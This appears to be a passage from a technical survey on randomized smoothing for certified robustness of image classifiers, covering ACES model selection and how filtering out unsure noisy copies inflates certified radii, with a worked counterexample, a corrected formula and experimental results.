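A system can also choose between two classifiers for each image instead of blending their scores. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) describes ACES, which uses a smoothed selector to send each image to either a smoothed classifier or an accurate unsmoothed one. The selector uses the entropy of the smoothed classifier's underlying network, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes. Each noisy copy of the image on which the entropy is below a threshold counts as a vote for the smoothed classifier.

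If the smoothed classifier wins that vote, its label is certified within the smaller of two radii, one for the selector's choice and one for the label. If the unsmoothed model wins, its label is not certified. If sampling cannot determine the winner, the system returns a label only when both models agree on it. The proof is similar to Sun and colleagues' proof for their noise selector.

Horváth and colleagues tested ACES on ImageNet with σ = 0.5, using an EfficientNet-B7 as the accurate model and a smaller ResNet-50 for smoothing. All entries in the table except the threshold are percentages. The limits on how many labels differ come from the two models' accuracies, as they did for denoising.

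| Entropy threshold | Sent to the smoothed model | Clean accuracy | Labels that differ from the accurate model's | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 45.0 | 80.0 | 3.4 to 36.6 | 32.6 | 28.2 |
| 0.2 | 63.8 | 75.4 | 8.0 to 41.2 | 41.2 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 78.0 | 68.8 | 14.6 to 47.8 | 44.4 | 39.2 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 57.2 | 26.2 to 59.4 | 48.8 | 42.2 |

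At a threshold of 0.1, the system keeps two thirds of the smoothed model's certified accuracy at radius 1.0, and its clean accuracy is only 3.4 points below the accurate model's. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* names ACES as one of very few methods that try to reduce the accuracy lost to smoothing.

However, the high clean accuracy comes largely from images that are not certified. At that threshold, 80.0 percent of the images get the right label, but only 33.6 percent are certified at a radius of 0.25. The images that go to the accurate model keep their original score exactly, but also the original model's weakness to attacks. A mixture instead moves every score part of the way back toward the original, and can still certify any image with a high enough smoothed score.

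### Discarding unsure copies

Some systems discard noisy copies on which the network is unsure and count votes only among the rest. This tends to raise the winning class's share of the vote, but it can void the certificate. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) describes a system that discards nine copies out of ten and gives 90 percent of the remaining copies the same label. The winning class has a reported score of 0.9, but only 9 percent of all copies were both kept and given that label.

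Their one-dimensional counterexample has σ = 1 and two classes. The network gives class 1 probability 9^u/(1 + 9^u) at a point u, and the system keeps a copy only if one class has probability above 0.9. It therefore keeps copies below −1, which vote for class 0, and copies above 1, which vote for class 1. By symmetry, the filtered prediction changes at 0.

At the input −0.1, the filter keeps the 18.4 percent of copies that are below −1 and the 13.6 percent that are above 1, so class 0 gets 57.6 percent of the surviving votes. Putting that share into the Gaussian formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at a distance of 0.1. Without the filter, class 0 would get 54.0 percent of the votes, and the formula would give exactly 0.1. The filter raises class 0's share without moving the classifier's boundary, so the formula gives too large a radius.

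The Gaussian proof limits how fast the share of all copies in a fixed region can change. The share among surviving copies is a ratio, and an attack changes both its numerator and denominator. If the surviving copies come from the far tails of the noise, a small move can greatly change their relative numbers. In a version of the example that keeps only copies below −5 or above 5, class 0 gets 90 percent of the surviving votes at −0.21. The formula then gives a radius of 1.28, six times the true distance. Khilji and colleagues prove that if the filter can be anything, the surviving shares alone don't guarantee any positive radius.

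To correct the certificate, count each class as a share of all the copies, including the discarded ones. Let s₁ be the share of all copies that survive and vote for the winner, and s₂ the same for the runner-up. Then

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(s₁) − Φ⁻¹(s₂)]

Each share is the average of a fixed function that is 1 for copies that survive with a given label and 0 for others, so the ordinary Gaussian bound applies to it. In the counterexample, s₁ is Φ(−0.9) and s₂ is Φ(−1.1), so the radius is exactly 0.1. The prediction doesn't change, because dividing both shares by the number of survivors does not affect which is larger. If 9 percent of all copies survive and vote for the winner and 1 percent survive and vote for the runner-up, the valid radius is 0.49σ, not the 1.28σ computed from a score of 0.9.

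Khilji and colleagues tested the released image version of AuditVotes, which keeps only copies with a top probability above 0.9. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, calculating the certificate from the vote shares among the kept copies gave an apparent certified accuracy of 60.1 percent at a radius of 0.5. The corrected certificate gave 32.0 percent, and ordinary voting without a filter gave 39.2 percent. Among 128 images selected before running the model, they found 12 whose filtered label changed inside the claimed radius.

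The ordinary formula remains valid for vote shares among the kept copies if the filter keeps a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A filter that keeps copies whose average brightness falls within one range meets this condition. A confidence filter usually does not, because it keeps separate regions for different classes and discards the uncertain region between them.

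Some other filters allow a larger certified radius than the corrected certificate gives. If the noise in the copies a filter keeps never has a variance above σ² in any direction, wherever the input moves, a certificate can use the vote shares among those copies with a different formula. The researchers built such a filter, which keeps copies in two parallel bands, and tested it on 2,000 images similar to CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.5, this certificate covered 381 correctly classified images and the corrected Gaussian certificate covered none, but ordinary voting without a filter covered 529.
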